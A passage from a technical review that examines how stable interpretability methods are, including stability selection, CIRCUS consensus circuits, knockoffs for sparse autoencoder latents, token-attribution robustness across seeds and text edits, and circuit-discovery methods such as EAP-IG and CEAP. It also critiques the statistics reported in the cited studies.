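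Melikechi and Miller argue mainly that the bounds are too cautious. In simulations with 20 relevant variables out of 1,000, the lasso tuned for prediction selected about 14 relevant variables and more than 50 irrelevant ones. Stability selection usually selected no irrelevant variables but found few of the relevant ones. Their alternative scores each item at a range of penalties and averages the scores. The score is (2f − 1)² or (2f − 1)³, where f is the item's selection frequency, or zero if f is below a half. On colon cancer data with 1,908 genes and a target of half a false selection on average, the original method selected one gene and the cubic version of the new method selected 16.

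For the 16,384 latents, with 50 pairs and a single penalty, the squared version would lower the bound for items with a frequency of 0.9 from 0.8 to about 0.02. But it needs the stronger assumption that the chance of the selector picking a noise item in all four halves of two splits is at most (k̄/d)⁴, as if the two splits used separate data.

Subsampling cannot detect an error that every run makes. *SeqMaestro* (Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026), a system that looks for patterns in DNA and RNA sequences, therefore uses recurrence across half-samples as only one of three tests. It also checks whether a feature is associated with the outcome on its own, and whether removing it makes the model less accurate.

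### CIRCUS: varying the thresholds instead of the data

*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) adapts stability selection to circuits by keeping the data fixed and varying the analyst's pruning thresholds. The method starts from an attribution graph for a single prompt. Most of the graph's nodes are features from a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the SAE and stands in for the model's MLP blocks. Each edge's weight is the direct effect of one node on another.

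Analysts prune these graphs with one threshold for nodes and one for edges. A node threshold of 0.6, for example, keeps the most influential nodes that together account for 60% of the influence. CIRCUS prunes the same graph under several pairs of thresholds and computes the share of settings in which each edge survives. Edges that survive every setting are "core" and form the consensus circuit. Those that survive at least half are "contingent", and the rest are "noise".

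The settings must not be nested. If every edge that survives the strictest setting also survives the others, the consensus is just the strictest circuit, and combining the settings adds nothing. This happened on every prompt Parekh tried with node and edge thresholds of (0.6, 0.95), (0.8, 0.98) and (0.9, 0.99), where each pair is looser than the one before. When settings are nested, an edge's survival rate reflects little more than its position in the influence ranking.

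Parekh avoids this by crossing the thresholds. The setting (0.6, 0.99) keeps few nodes but most of the edges between them, while (0.9, 0.95) keeps many nodes and prunes the edges harder. With nine such settings, on short factual prompts such as questions about capitals, the results were:

| | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 50 | 20 |
| Average Jaccard index between settings | 0.33 | 0.35 |
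| Prompts where the consensus equals one setting's circuit | 8 | 0 |
| Influence retained by the consensus | 81% | 89% |
| Wins against the most influential edges | 47 | 19 |
| Wins against random edges | 37 | 20 |

Influence retained is the share of the graph's total absolute edge weight that the consensus keeps. Both comparison sets have as many edges as the consensus, and their edges come from the union of the circuits from all settings.

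The wins are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't clearly define them. They are very unlikely to refer to influence retained as defined above. A small random sample of the union would keep far less than 81% of the total weight, yet random edges did at least as well as the consensus on 13 Gemma prompts.

Parekh describes the consensus as about 40 times smaller than the union. That ratio matches a consensus of 625 edges, or 2.5% of the union, which appears to come from the three nested settings. If so, the consensus is the same as the circuit from the strictest setting. It retained 78% of the influence. With a five-by-five grid of thresholds, the consensus had roughly 180 to 265 edges and retained 72 to 74%. That grid also includes a setting that is strictest on both thresholds, so its consensus may be close to the circuit from that setting alone.

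The patching experiment is better evidence that the consensus nodes affect the model's output. For 20 prompts, Parekh replaced the activations of these nodes with those from a prompt that had a different answer, and measured how far the output shifted towards that answer. The average shift was 19.4, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random nodes and 1.6 for nodes matched on influence (p = 0.0004). Patching every node in the union gave 34.2, so the consensus nodes produced 57% of the largest shift available. The comparison with matched nodes suggests that knowing a node survived every setting adds information beyond its influence.

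Other results are less favourable. In a separate analysis with three settings, an edge's survival rate correlated only weakly (0.29) with the effect of removing it. The best single setting for each prompt also beat the consensus on 44 of the 50 Gemma prompts and 14 of the 20 Llama prompts, although an analyst could not know that setting in advance. Computing the consensus adds only 5.5% to the running time.

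Meinshausen and Bühlmann's error bound does not apply to CIRCUS, as Parekh acknowledges. The bound's proof relies on the selector making independent choices on two separate halves of the data. In CIRCUS, the analyst picks nine settings and they all prune the same graph, so they share any error in its edge weights. An irrelevant edge with a mistakenly large weight could survive every setting. A survival rate of 1 shows that an edge's inclusion doesn't depend on which of the chosen thresholds is used, but it does not measure how often the edge would recur on other prompts. Measuring that requires circuits from resampled prompts.

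### Knockoffs: error control for the latents of a fixed SAE

Model-X knockoffs, a method from *Panning for Gold* (2016), limit the false discovery rate without repeated runs. This rate is the expected share of false selections among the selected items. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used knockoffs to find SAE latents associated with a text's sentiment.

The method generates a synthetic counterpart for each latent, called a knockoff, without using the labels. The knockoffs have the same correlations with one another and with the other latents as the originals do. A classifier with a lasso penalty then learns to predict the labels from the latents and knockoffs together. Each latent's score, W, is the absolute value of its coefficient minus the absolute value of its knockoff's coefficient.

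For an irrelevant latent, W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of latents with scores below −t therefore estimates how many irrelevant ones have scores above t. The procedure picks the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

where q is the target false discovery rate, and selects the latents with scores of at least t.

Enkhbayar used 4,096 sentences from film reviews, the small language model Pythia-70M, and an SAE with 32,768 latents. Estimating the correlations requires more sentences than latents, so the analysis covered only the 512 latents with the highest average activation. With q = 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and the procedure selected 129 latents. The formula implies that at most 11 latents scored −0.158 or lower.

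Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of these latents carry information about sentiment and 75% do not. But controlling the false discovery rate limits false selections, not omissions, so some of the 383 rejected latents may be relevant too. The paper also says that at most 10% of the 129 selected latents are false selections, whereas the guarantee applies to the average proportion over many repetitions.

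Knockoffs require the analyst to know the joint distribution of the latents, instead of assuming that noise items are exchangeable. Enkhbayar models this distribution as Gaussian, which fits SAE latents poorly because they are mostly zero. The latent with the third-highest score was active on only 5.2% of the sentences, while a Gaussian knockoff is non-zero on practically all of them. The classifier might then favour a latent over its knockoff because their distributions differ, and the error guarantee may fail. *Panning for Gold* includes preliminary simulations of what happens when the assumed distribution is wrong, but Enkhbayar doesn't test the effect for these latents.

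Duplicates are a problem here too. The method counts a latent as irrelevant if it adds no information about the label once the other 511 are known, so two identical latents would both be irrelevant. A selected latent is associated with the label, but the model may not use it. The knockoffs are random, and the paper reports results for only one seed. Rerunning with new knockoffs and computing Φ would show how much the list of 129 depends on the random draw. The guarantee also applies to only one trained SAE, and many of its latents may not reappear in another. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that the share of latents that recurred across seeds ranged from almost none to about 64%, depending on the SAE's sparsity setting.

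Knockoffs suit long lists better than stability selection does, if the knockoffs' assumptions hold. To keep 129 of the 512 latents at a threshold of 0.9, stability selection would need runs that select at least 0.9 × 129, or about 116, latents on average. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's bound would then allow 116²/(0.8 × 512), or about 33, false selections. With knockoffs, a 10% false discovery rate on a list of that length corresponds to about 13 false selections.

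## Experiments on token attributions

Researchers test the stability of token attributions mainly by retraining the model with a new seed and explaining the same text again, or by keeping the model and editing the text. Papers tend to call both "robustness", but the first method measures how much attributions vary with the training seed, while the second measures how much they change when the text is edited.

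Retraining tests whether an explanation holds beyond one copy of the model. If the explanations differ between copies, that doesn't prove the explanation method is faulty, because the copies may rely on different words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this point about the Rashomon set, the collection of models that do about equally well on a task. Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only "one arbitrary member" of that set. Researchers could check whether the models differ by masking the words each explanation lists as important, in both models. If each model's prediction changes after fewer words are masked from its own list than from the other's, the lists differ at least partly because the models do.

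Editing the text keeps the weights fixed, so training can't explain any difference between runs, but the change in input can. If an edit deletes "great" from "a great and moving film", a faithful method should now rank "moving" first, even though the label stays positive. To isolate the noise in the explanation method itself, researchers have to run it again on the same model and the same text.

### Retraining with a new seed

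The best-known retraining experiments date from 2021 to 2023 and used small BERT-family classifiers. We can infer little about current language models from their numerical results, but their design and its pitfalls still matter.

Zafar and colleagues trained pairs of classifiers from four pretrained models on four datasets: film-review sentences, long film reviews, financial headlines and short biographies. Training adjusted only the new top layers and at most the last two layers of the pretrained encoder. They also made an "untrained" classifier by replacing the top layers of a trained one with random values. Since those layers have learned nothing about the task, its explanations should be quite different from those of the trained classifiers.

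They compared the top quarter of tokens in each text, so the Jaccard index expected by chance is about 0.14 whatever the text's length. The table gives averages over the 16 combinations of model and dataset. The last column shows the overlap between trained classifiers, rescaled using the overlap with the untrained classifier as the expected value.

| Method | Two trained classifiers | Trained and untrained | Rescaled |
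|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.68 | 0.69 | −0.03 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| SHAP | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.51 |

All four methods look fairly stable compared with 0.14, but the gradient methods show almost no agreement beyond that found with the untrained classifier. For a headline about a fall in Nokia's share price, plain gradients gave the same eight tokens, including a comma and a full stop, for the trained and untrained classifiers. Such lists seem to depend mostly on the text and the pretrained encoder.

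The rescaling is somewhat harsh, because the untrained classifier has the same encoder as the trained one, while the second trained classifier may differ in two encoder layers. Even so, agreement between seeds is poor evidence that a gradient list reflects what the classifier learned. Image models have a similar problem. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) found that random maps, scored in the same way as real ones, did not have the overlap expected from area alone. The discrepancy also differed between architectures, so no single theoretical chance level works for all of them.

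The results vary widely around the averages, so a single stability figure for integrated gradients would mean little. On long film reviews, the overlap between its attributions for two trained classifiers was 0.36 with RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, and 0.82 with DistilBERT.

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, ran a harder test on ten copies of BERT pretrained from different random weights. They fine-tuned each copy on film-review sentences and compared the top quarter of tokens for all 45 pairs of models. Their own method, ALTI, estimates how much each token contributes to every other token's representation in a layer, then multiplies these contributions through the layers. ALTI's lists were more alike across the ten models than the gradient methods' lists, by both the Jaccard index and Spearman's correlation. ALTI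 also did better on faithfulness tests that remove the top tokens.

ALTI leaves out the classifier on top of the encoder, so it gives the same scores whichever label is being explained. Some of its stability may come from patterns that every copy of BERT shares. An untrained classifier would have been a useful baseline, but Ferrando and colleagues did not include one or correct the overlap for chance.

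### Rereading the REGEX figures

Li, He and colleagues (2023) tried to make explanations more stable by changing how the classifier is trained, in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*. Their procedure, REGEX, penalises steep gradients and large changes in output caused by small changes in input. It also pulls the model's attention weights towards the scores from integrated gradients. They trained four classifiers from different seeds and compared the top quarter of tokens by scaled attention, which multiplies attention weights by their gradients.

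| Jaccard index | Ordinary training | REGEX |
|---|---|---|
| Two trained classifiers (6 pairs) | 0.33 to 0.44 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
| Trained and untrained (4 pairs) | 0.16 to 0.27 | 0.12 to 0.28 |

All six trained REGEX pairs have overlap well above the chance level of 0.14, while the trained–untrained pair, at 0.12, is at chance. The results therefore look better than Li and colleagues suggest when they describe the overlap as still low because half of the trained pairs score below 0.5.

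For the lowest and highest trained pairs, Jaccard indices of 0.41 and 0.56 convert to 0.44 and 0.62 on Kuncheva's index. Both converted values are too high because each Jaccard figure is an average over many texts. For example, if two classifiers gave identical lists for half the texts and lists with a Jaccard index of 0.12 for the other half, the average Jaccard index would be 0.56, which converts to 0.62, but the average of Kuncheva's index would be 0.48.

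The improvement from REGEX is real, but REGEX trains the attention weights directly, and the test ranks tokens by a score built from those weights. The improvement also applies only to classifiers trained with REGEX, so it doesn't make scaled attention a more stable way to explain an existing classifier.

### More seeds, and simpler tasks

Four or even ten seeds give only a rough estimate of stability. Loncour and colleagues trained 200 models per dataset and used the extra seeds to study how stability depends on the task. They scored tokens with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network one layer at a time. This method always gives the same scores for the same model and input, so all the variation came from differences between the models.

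In one artificial task, every ten-word sentence contained either "John" or "James", and the explanations from 100 models were almost identical. Loncour and colleagues then replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" defined the second class. Stability for that class fell to around 0.7. An attribution method can only score words that are in the text, and no word in those sentences marks the class.

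Their measure is the Pearson correlation between one model's scores and the average scores of the other models. Random explanations score about zero, so the measure needs no further correction for chance. It is higher than the correlation between two single models because averaging removes noise. If every pair of models correlates at ρ, one model's correlation with the average of many others is about √ρ, so a value of 0.7 corresponds to only about 0.5 between two models.

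On real texts, stability differed between the task of telling astrophysics abstracts from number theory abstracts and that of telling French news articles from opinion pieces. Loncour and colleagues suspect this is because the abstracts have more distinctive vocabulary, but acknowledge that length or language could have contributed. The abstracts averaged 148 tokens and the articles 339, and the tasks also differed in language and pretrained model.

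Their seed changed several sources of randomness at once. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) varied these separately and found that the starting weights tended to affect explanations most.

Adding noise to a trained model's weights takes less compute than retraining it, but seems to be a poor substitute. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compared how attention ranks neighbouring tokens, and counted a pair as unstable if its order flipped more than 10% of the time. With added noise, 88% of pairs were unstable, compared with only 14.5% across five fine-tuning runs. The paper calls this evidence preliminary.

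### Running the explanation method again

Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *More Than Words*, measured SHAP's noise by running it ten times on the same classifier and text. They did this first with tokens as the items and then with sentences. For BERT on long film reviews, the sentence lists had a higher Jaccard index than the token lists, by a median of 0.62. The index can't exceed 1, so it must have been 0.38 or less for the token lists on at least half the reviews.

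This is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiment, where SHAP lists from two separately trained BERT classifiers had an average overlap of 0.68 on the same dataset. Lists from two models should not overlap more than lists from two runs on one model. The earlier experiment may have used the same random subsets of tokens for both classifiers, which would have made their sampling errors similar and increased the overlap. Anyone who compares SHAP across models should draw new subsets for each model and also report the overlap between repeated runs on one model.

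Using sentences makes the explanations more stable mainly because there are far fewer subsets to test. SHAP tested a little over 2,048 subsets per text. A review with 200 tokens has 2²⁰⁰ possible subsets, while a review with 11 sentences has only 2,048, so SHAP can test them all. When the researchers instead ran SHAP on tokens and added up the scores within each sentence, the sentence lists often varied more than the token lists. Chance also accounts for a small part of the gain. In a four-sentence review, the top quarter is one sentence, and two random picks agree a quarter of the time, so the chance level is 0.25, compared with 0.14 for tokens. *More Than Words* doesn't correct for this, but the effect is small next to a difference of 0.62.

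Sentences had a higher median overlap than tokens across retrained classifiers in eight of twelve combinations of model and dataset, but tokens were more stable on Wikipedia articles with all four models.

### Editing the text

Few groups can afford to retrain a large language model many times, so studies of larger models mostly edit the input text instead. In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wanted a test that companies could run on models they can access only through an interface. They compared two encoder models, BERT and RoBERTa, with four decoder models, which generate text from left to right. The decoders were Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion. All six models classified news items, long film reviews and short sentences from film reviews.

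There were six kinds of edit:

- swapping neighbouring characters
- deleting characters
- replacing words with synonyms
- deleting words
- shuffling words locally
- translating the text into German and back

Except for translation, the edits changed 5, 10 or 20% of the characters or words. With 200 texts per dataset, this gave 64,800 comparisons.

Zhang and colleagues explained each prediction with leave-one-out, which removes each word in turn and records the drop in the probability of the predicted label. They then measured the flip rate, the share of cases in which the edit changed the most important word. It averaged 0.47 for the encoders, 0.15 for the two smallest decoders and 0.08 for the largest. The Jaccard index for the top five words averaged 0.60 to 0.62 for the encoders and 0.85 to 0.89 for the decoders. Changed predictions can't account for the gap, because the encoders kept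 the same label in at least 99% of cases and their flip rate was still about 0.47 in those cases.

Deleting words had the largest effect, with flip rates of 0.83 for encoders and 0.20 for decoders. Some of these flips are unavoidable because random deletion removes the most important word in up to 12% of cases, averaged over the three severities. Deleting 20% of the words removes one of the top five on average, so even if the other four stay in the list, the Jaccard index is only 4/6, or 0.67. A fairer measure would leave deleted words out of the comparison. Synonyms and back-translation caused flips in 3% of cases or fewer for both kinds of model.

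*Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) also tested paraphrases and found that its stability score fell even when the label stayed the same. On film-review sentences, the score fell from 0.110 to 0.095 for BERT and from 0.200 to 0.179 for RoBERTa. But DistilBERT scored only 0.006 on the original sentences. Without a chance level for each model, it is hard to say whether either drop is large.

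### A fixed top five in short and long texts

Zhang and colleagues did not correct the top-five overlap for chance or text length, although the overlap expected by chance depends heavily on length when the number of selected words is fixed. Zafar and colleagues, who used the same two datasets, report an average of 19 words for the film-review sentences and 227 for the long reviews. Five words are a quarter of a 20-word text, where two random top fives have an average Jaccard index of 0.15. They are 2% of a 230-word text, where the average is 0.01. The average rises to 0.35 for ten-word texts, and in a five-word text any two top fives contain the same words.

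The next table shows the published averages converted to Kuncheva's index, assuming 20 words per sentence and 230 per review. The conversion is approximate, as it was for REGEX.

| Model | Jaccard, sentences | Jaccard, reviews | Kuncheva, sentences | Kuncheva, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.713 | 0.487 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| RoBERTa | 0.743 | 0.475 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.880 | 0.858 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
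| Llama 8B | 0.885 | 0.848 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.876 | 0.859 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Llama 70B | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The encoders are still less stable on long reviews, though the gap is smaller than the Jaccard figures suggest. The flip rate is also higher on reviews, rising for BERT from 0.41 on sentences to 0.59. Chance explains little of that rise, because two random picks of a single word almost never agree in either kind of text. For the three smaller decoders, the apparent advantage of short sentences disappears. Comparisons between models on the same dataset don't have this problem, since all the models explained the same texts.

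Even after correcting for chance, picking the top five of 20 words is a different task from picking the top five of 230. The first covers a good deal of the sentence, while the second may be an arbitrary choice among many words with nearly equal scores. Taking a fixed percentage solves the baseline problem but gives 57 words for a long review, more than most people would read as an explanation. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) calls the choice of k an open question. Another option is to keep the fewest words that together account for a set share of the total attribution, as *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* does. The lists then differ in size, so comparing them requires a measure such as Φ.

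### Is the decoders' advantage real?

The encoders in the enterprise study have 110 to 125 million parameters and the smallest decoder has 7 billion, so the study can't separate the effects of architecture from those of size, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

Ties are a more serious concern. When several words have the same importance, the method picks the leftmost. If a large model is so confident that removing any one word leaves the reported probability unchanged, every word has an importance of zero, and the method returns the first five words of the text, both before and after most edits. The explanation would then look very stable while containing no information. Zhang and colleagues consider whether high confidence could distort their results, but their check only removes cases in which the label changed, and ties can occur when it doesn't. They don't report the number of ties.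 That number, or how often the first word ranked first, would show whether the decoders' advantage is real.

The researchers also tried LIME on 180 of the BERT cases, where it had a flip rate of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for leave-one-out. They conclude that the instability comes from the encoder rather than the choice of method. But LIME samples randomly, so some of its flips would have happened without any edit. Running LIME twice on the unedited text would show how many flips the sampling causes.

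### Attributions for generated text

A classifier's label probability can be explained directly, but for generated text, researchers first have to turn a change in the output into a number. In *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE*, Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025) remove or replace words in a prompt and measure how much the meaning of the response changes. They then fit a linear model, as LIME does, and use its coefficients to score each word's importance.

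To test stability, Dehghani and colleagues added one token to the end of each of ten prompts and compared the sets of important words before and after. The average Jaccard index was 0.62 for GPT-3.5, 0.45 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.44 for Claude 2.1, all now old models. The researchers conclude that GPT-3.5's attributions are the least sensitive to trivial changes.

The paper doesn't give the size of the sets or a chance level, and both could change the conclusion. If three of the six words in the example prompt "What is the meaning of life?" count as important, two random sets have an average Jaccard index of 0.37, not far below the scores of Llama and Claude. For long prompts with few important words, the same scores would be well above chance.

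When Dehghani and colleagues ran gSMILE ten times on that one prompt without changing it, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.005 for GPT-3.5, 0.033 for Claude and 0.066 for Llama. GPT-3.5 may therefore have seemed most stable partly because its scores vary least from run to run, regardless of changes to the prompt.

Some of this variation can come from the model's sampling. Language models usually pick each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different responses. *llmSHAP* (2025) points out that some of the mathematical properties that justify Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, can fail when outputs are resampled. Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem by always taking the most probable token. Averaging over several responses also reduces the noise, but requires more computation.

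Repetition is a further problem in long prompts, where an instruction may appear in both the system message and the conversation history. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with RISE, which scores whole units of context, such as an instruction or a retrieved document. To score a unit, RISE takes the information it adds about the output beyond the rest of the prompt and divides that amount by the sum of such amounts for all units.

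Sengupta and colleagues claim that adding a redundant unit leaves the scores of the original units unchanged. Their own result for exact duplicates contradicts this. If someone pastes an instruction into the prompt a second time, neither copy adds anything when the other is present, so both score zero. The original instruction can drop from the highest score to zero while the output stays the same.

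Using larger units also raises the chance level, because a prompt has far fewer units than words. In a prompt with eight units, two random top fives have an average Jaccard index of 0.47.

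## Experiments on circuits and attribution graphs

Circuits are easier to compare across prompts than token attributions, because a model's edges are the same for every prompt. But edge scores are usually approximations, and the number of selected edges can vary greatly between runs.

### How noisy the edge scores are

Patching a single edge with its value from the corrupted prompt gives that edge's exact score. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the scores of all edges at once. It multiplies the difference between an edge's clean and corrupted values by the gradient of the output with respect to the edge's value. The gradient at a single point can be misleading, so a variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over many steps between the two prompts.

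Méloux and colleagues calculated exact scores for every edge of GPT-2 small and compared them with estimates from edge attribution patching (EAP). The standard deviation of an edge's exact score across prompts was often about half its mean, while the standard deviation of its EAP score often exceeded the mean. The importance of an edge therefore varies between prompts even when measured exactly, and EAP's approximation adds to the variation.

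Noisy scores don't necessarily produce unstable circuits, because averaging over prompts reduces the noise. If the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts equals its mean, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean, and an edge that scores 30% above the cut-off will rarely drop out. Circuits become unstable when many edges score close to the cut-off, as genes did in the breast cancer data.

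### Resampling the prompts

To measure the effect on whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 1B and the instruction-tuned version of that Llama model. They used three standard tasks:

- **Indirect object:** complete "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to" with "Mary".
- **Greater-than:** complete "The war lasted from the year 1342 to the year 13" with a number above 42.
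- **Verb agreement:** choose the verb form that matches a singular or plural noun.

The experiments changed the prompts by drawing 100 bootstrap samples, generating new datasets or paraphrasing. The table gives the average Jaccard index over pairs of circuits.

| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
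| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Indirect object, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Verb agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Verb agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Published average | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |
| Average of the first five rows | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

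The published averages are not quite comparable, because the verb-agreement prompts were too simple to paraphrase. On the five combinations that have all three figures, the bootstrap average falls to 0.43. The perfect score for GPT-2 small on verb agreement also means little, because that circuit has only one edge.

The higher figures for new datasets and paraphrases are doubtful evidence for Méloux and colleagues' view that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts than to sampling noise. Two new datasets of the same size and from the same source should differ about as much as two bootstrap samples do, because the bootstrap imitates drawing new data. A gap as large as 0.43 against 0.75 suggests that the generated datasets were larger, more uniform or otherwise different from the original. The circuit errors also suggest such a difference. For Llama on the indirect-object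 task, circuits from bootstrap samples gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from new datasets.

Similar averages can also come from very different distributions of overlap. Llama's bootstrap averages are 0.42 on the greater-than task and 0.39 on the indirect-object task, but the standard deviations across pairs are 0.08 and 0.33. So most pairs of circuits overlap to a similar degree on the greater-than task, while some pairs are far more alike than others on the indirect-object task. Méloux and colleagues found several peaks in some of GPT-2's distributions. This could mean that several distinct circuits fit the data, or just that a few borderline edges appear in some circuits and not others.

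They also conclude that circuits are harder to identify reliably in larger models. On the indirect-object task, GPT-2 small scores much higher than the two Llama models, but with the default settings its circuits had about 20 edges and the Llama circuits had seven. Swapping one edge for another lowers the Jaccard index to 0.90 for a circuit of 20 edges and to 0.75 for a circuit of seven, so part of the difference may be due to circuit size.

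### Changing the settings

Next, Méloux and colleagues kept the data fixed and changed the search settings. They compared each circuit with a "median" circuit for the same model and task, and reported the circuit's size and its Jaccard index with the median. These two numbers and the median's size determine how many edges the two circuits share. The next table gives the number of shared edges for the indirect-object task, where the median has six edges for Llama Instruct and seven for the base model.

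| Setting | Instruct: edges | Shared | Jaccard | Base: edges | Shared | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3 | 2 | 0.286 | 7 | 4 | 0.400 |
| EAP-IG, default | 7 | 2 | 0.182 | 7 | 7 | 1.000 |
| EAP-IG, mean values | 7 | 2 | 0.182 | 5 | 5 | 0.714 |
| EAP-IG, mean values by position | 6 | 6 | 1.000 | 8 | 5 | 0.500 |
| EAP-IG, median over prompts | 6 | 6 | 1.000 | 11 | 5 | 0.385 |
| EAP-IG on activations | 12 | 2 | 0.125 | 117 | 5 | 0.042 |
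| Gradients at the two end points | 9 | 1 | 0.071 | 448 | 7 | 0.016 |

The "mean values" settings replace an edge's value with its average over the dataset instead of with its value under the corrupted prompt. EAP-IG on activations interpolates between internal activations, not between inputs.

For Llama Instruct, the circuits with three, seven and 12 edges each share the same two edges with the median circuit. Their Jaccard indices of 0.286, 0.182 and 0.125 differ only because the circuits differ in size. For the base model, the 448-edge circuit contains the whole median circuit but scores 0.016, the highest score possible for those sizes. Four other circuits, with five to 117 edges, each share five of the median circuit's seven edges, yet their scores range from 0.042 to 0.714. The settings therefore agree on a small core much more for the base model than for Llama Instruct, but the Jaccard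 indices alone do not show this.

The choice of reference matters too. The median appears to be the most central of the seven circuits, not a majority vote over edges. For Llama Instruct, the median's six edges appear only nine times in total across the five circuits that differ from it, which is too few for every edge to be in most of the seven circuits. The table also doesn't show whether the two seven-edge circuits agree with each other.

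Every Llama Instruct circuit gives a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so the disagreement is among circuits that explain little of the model's behaviour. This error rate also varies between two settings that return the same six edges. It is 69% with one and 82% with the other, presumably because they fill in the edges left out of the circuit differently.

Different circuits can also have similarly low errors. For GPT-2 small on verb agreement, all but one of the settings returned the same single edge, with errors of at most 8%. The exception, EAP-IG on activations, returned 21 other edges, with an error of 5%.

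In a broader test on the greater-than task, Méloux and colleagues varied the data and settings together and obtained 330 circuits for GPT-2 small. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 possible edges appeared in any circuit, so the circuits were far from random. But few edges recurred reliably: four were in more than 80% of the circuits, and 17 in at least 60%. The most frequent, from the MLP block in layer 10 to the output, appeared in 92%. As with CIRCUS, these frequencies describe the chosen mix of settings and have no error guarantee.

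The corrupted prompt is also a setting that the experimenter chooses. Méloux and colleagues created it by adding random noise to the token representations, and the circuits changed with the strength of the noise. Overlap between circuits varied most, relative to its mean, at a strength of about 0.2. Small and large disturbances may travel through different parts of the network, in which case the two circuits describe responses to different disturbances.

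### A bar of 0.8

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. For two circuits of equal size, a Jaccard index of 0.8 corresponds to a Dice index of 0.89 and, when the circuits are sparse, to a Φ of about 0.89. This threshold is much stricter than the one for "excellent" on the kappa scale, which is 0.75 and corresponds to a Jaccard index of 0.6.

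In the bootstrap results, only the one-edge circuit passes the 0.8 threshold. Four of the eight combinations pass at 0.6, and none falls below 0.25, the upper limit of the kappa scale's "poor" range. So whether most of these circuits count as unstable depends largely on which convention the reader adopts.

The 0.8 threshold is also harder for small circuits to pass. If two circuits have k edges each and differ in one, their Jaccard index is (k − 1)/(k + 1), which is above 0.8 only if k is at least ten. Two 20-edge circuits can differ in two edges and still score 0.82. Two random selections of 90% of a model's edges also score 0.82 on average, so the threshold is meaningless for circuits that large.

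A low bootstrap stability score may only mean that more prompts are needed. Setting a minimum score is still useful, because if circuits from resamples of the same prompts differ widely, readers have little reason to trust the particular edges in a published diagram.

### A steadier way to score edges

Some of the instability comes from the scoring method, and researchers can reduce it. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose conductance-based EAP (CEAP), which changes how EAP-IG combines its gradients. Let a₀ to a_K be the values on an edge at K + 1 evenly spaced points from the corrupted input to the clean one, and let gₖ be the gradient at point k. The two scores are

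EAP-IG = (a_K − a₀) · (g₀ + … + g_{K−1})/K

CEAP = Σ gₖ · (aₖ₊₁ − aₖ), summed over k from 0 to K − 1

EAP-IG gives every gradient the same weight, while CEAP weights each one by how far the edge's value moves in that step. Suppose the value rises by 1/3, 1 and 1/3 over three steps, with gradients of 1, 0 and 1. The edge changes the output by 2/3, which is also its CEAP score. EAP-IG multiplies the total movement of 5/3 by the average gradient of 2/3 and gets 1.11, so it would rank this edge above another that changes the output steadily by 1.

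Wu and colleagues prove that when the output is a sum of separate branches, conductance always ranks the branches correctly, but EAP-IG may not. The proof doesn't cover branches that interact, as they do in a real network, where patching some edges also changes how the rest behave.

Wu and colleagues compared the methods on the same three tasks that Méloux and colleagues used, with two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. For each task, they drew four subsets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000. For each sentence template, they built circuits of various sizes from the four subsets and averaged the Jaccard index over the six pairs. CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more. Fixing the size removes the main problem with the settings table, because the Jaccard index of two circuits of nearly equal size can come close to 1. But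 six pairs from four subsets give only a rough idea of the uncertainty.

A method could score well on this test by choosing the same edges for every task. Wu and colleagues checked whether CEAP's circuits reproduce the models' behaviour and found them about as faithful as EAP-IG's, with neither method consistently better. Comparing each method's circuits for unrelated tasks would test for this problem more directly.

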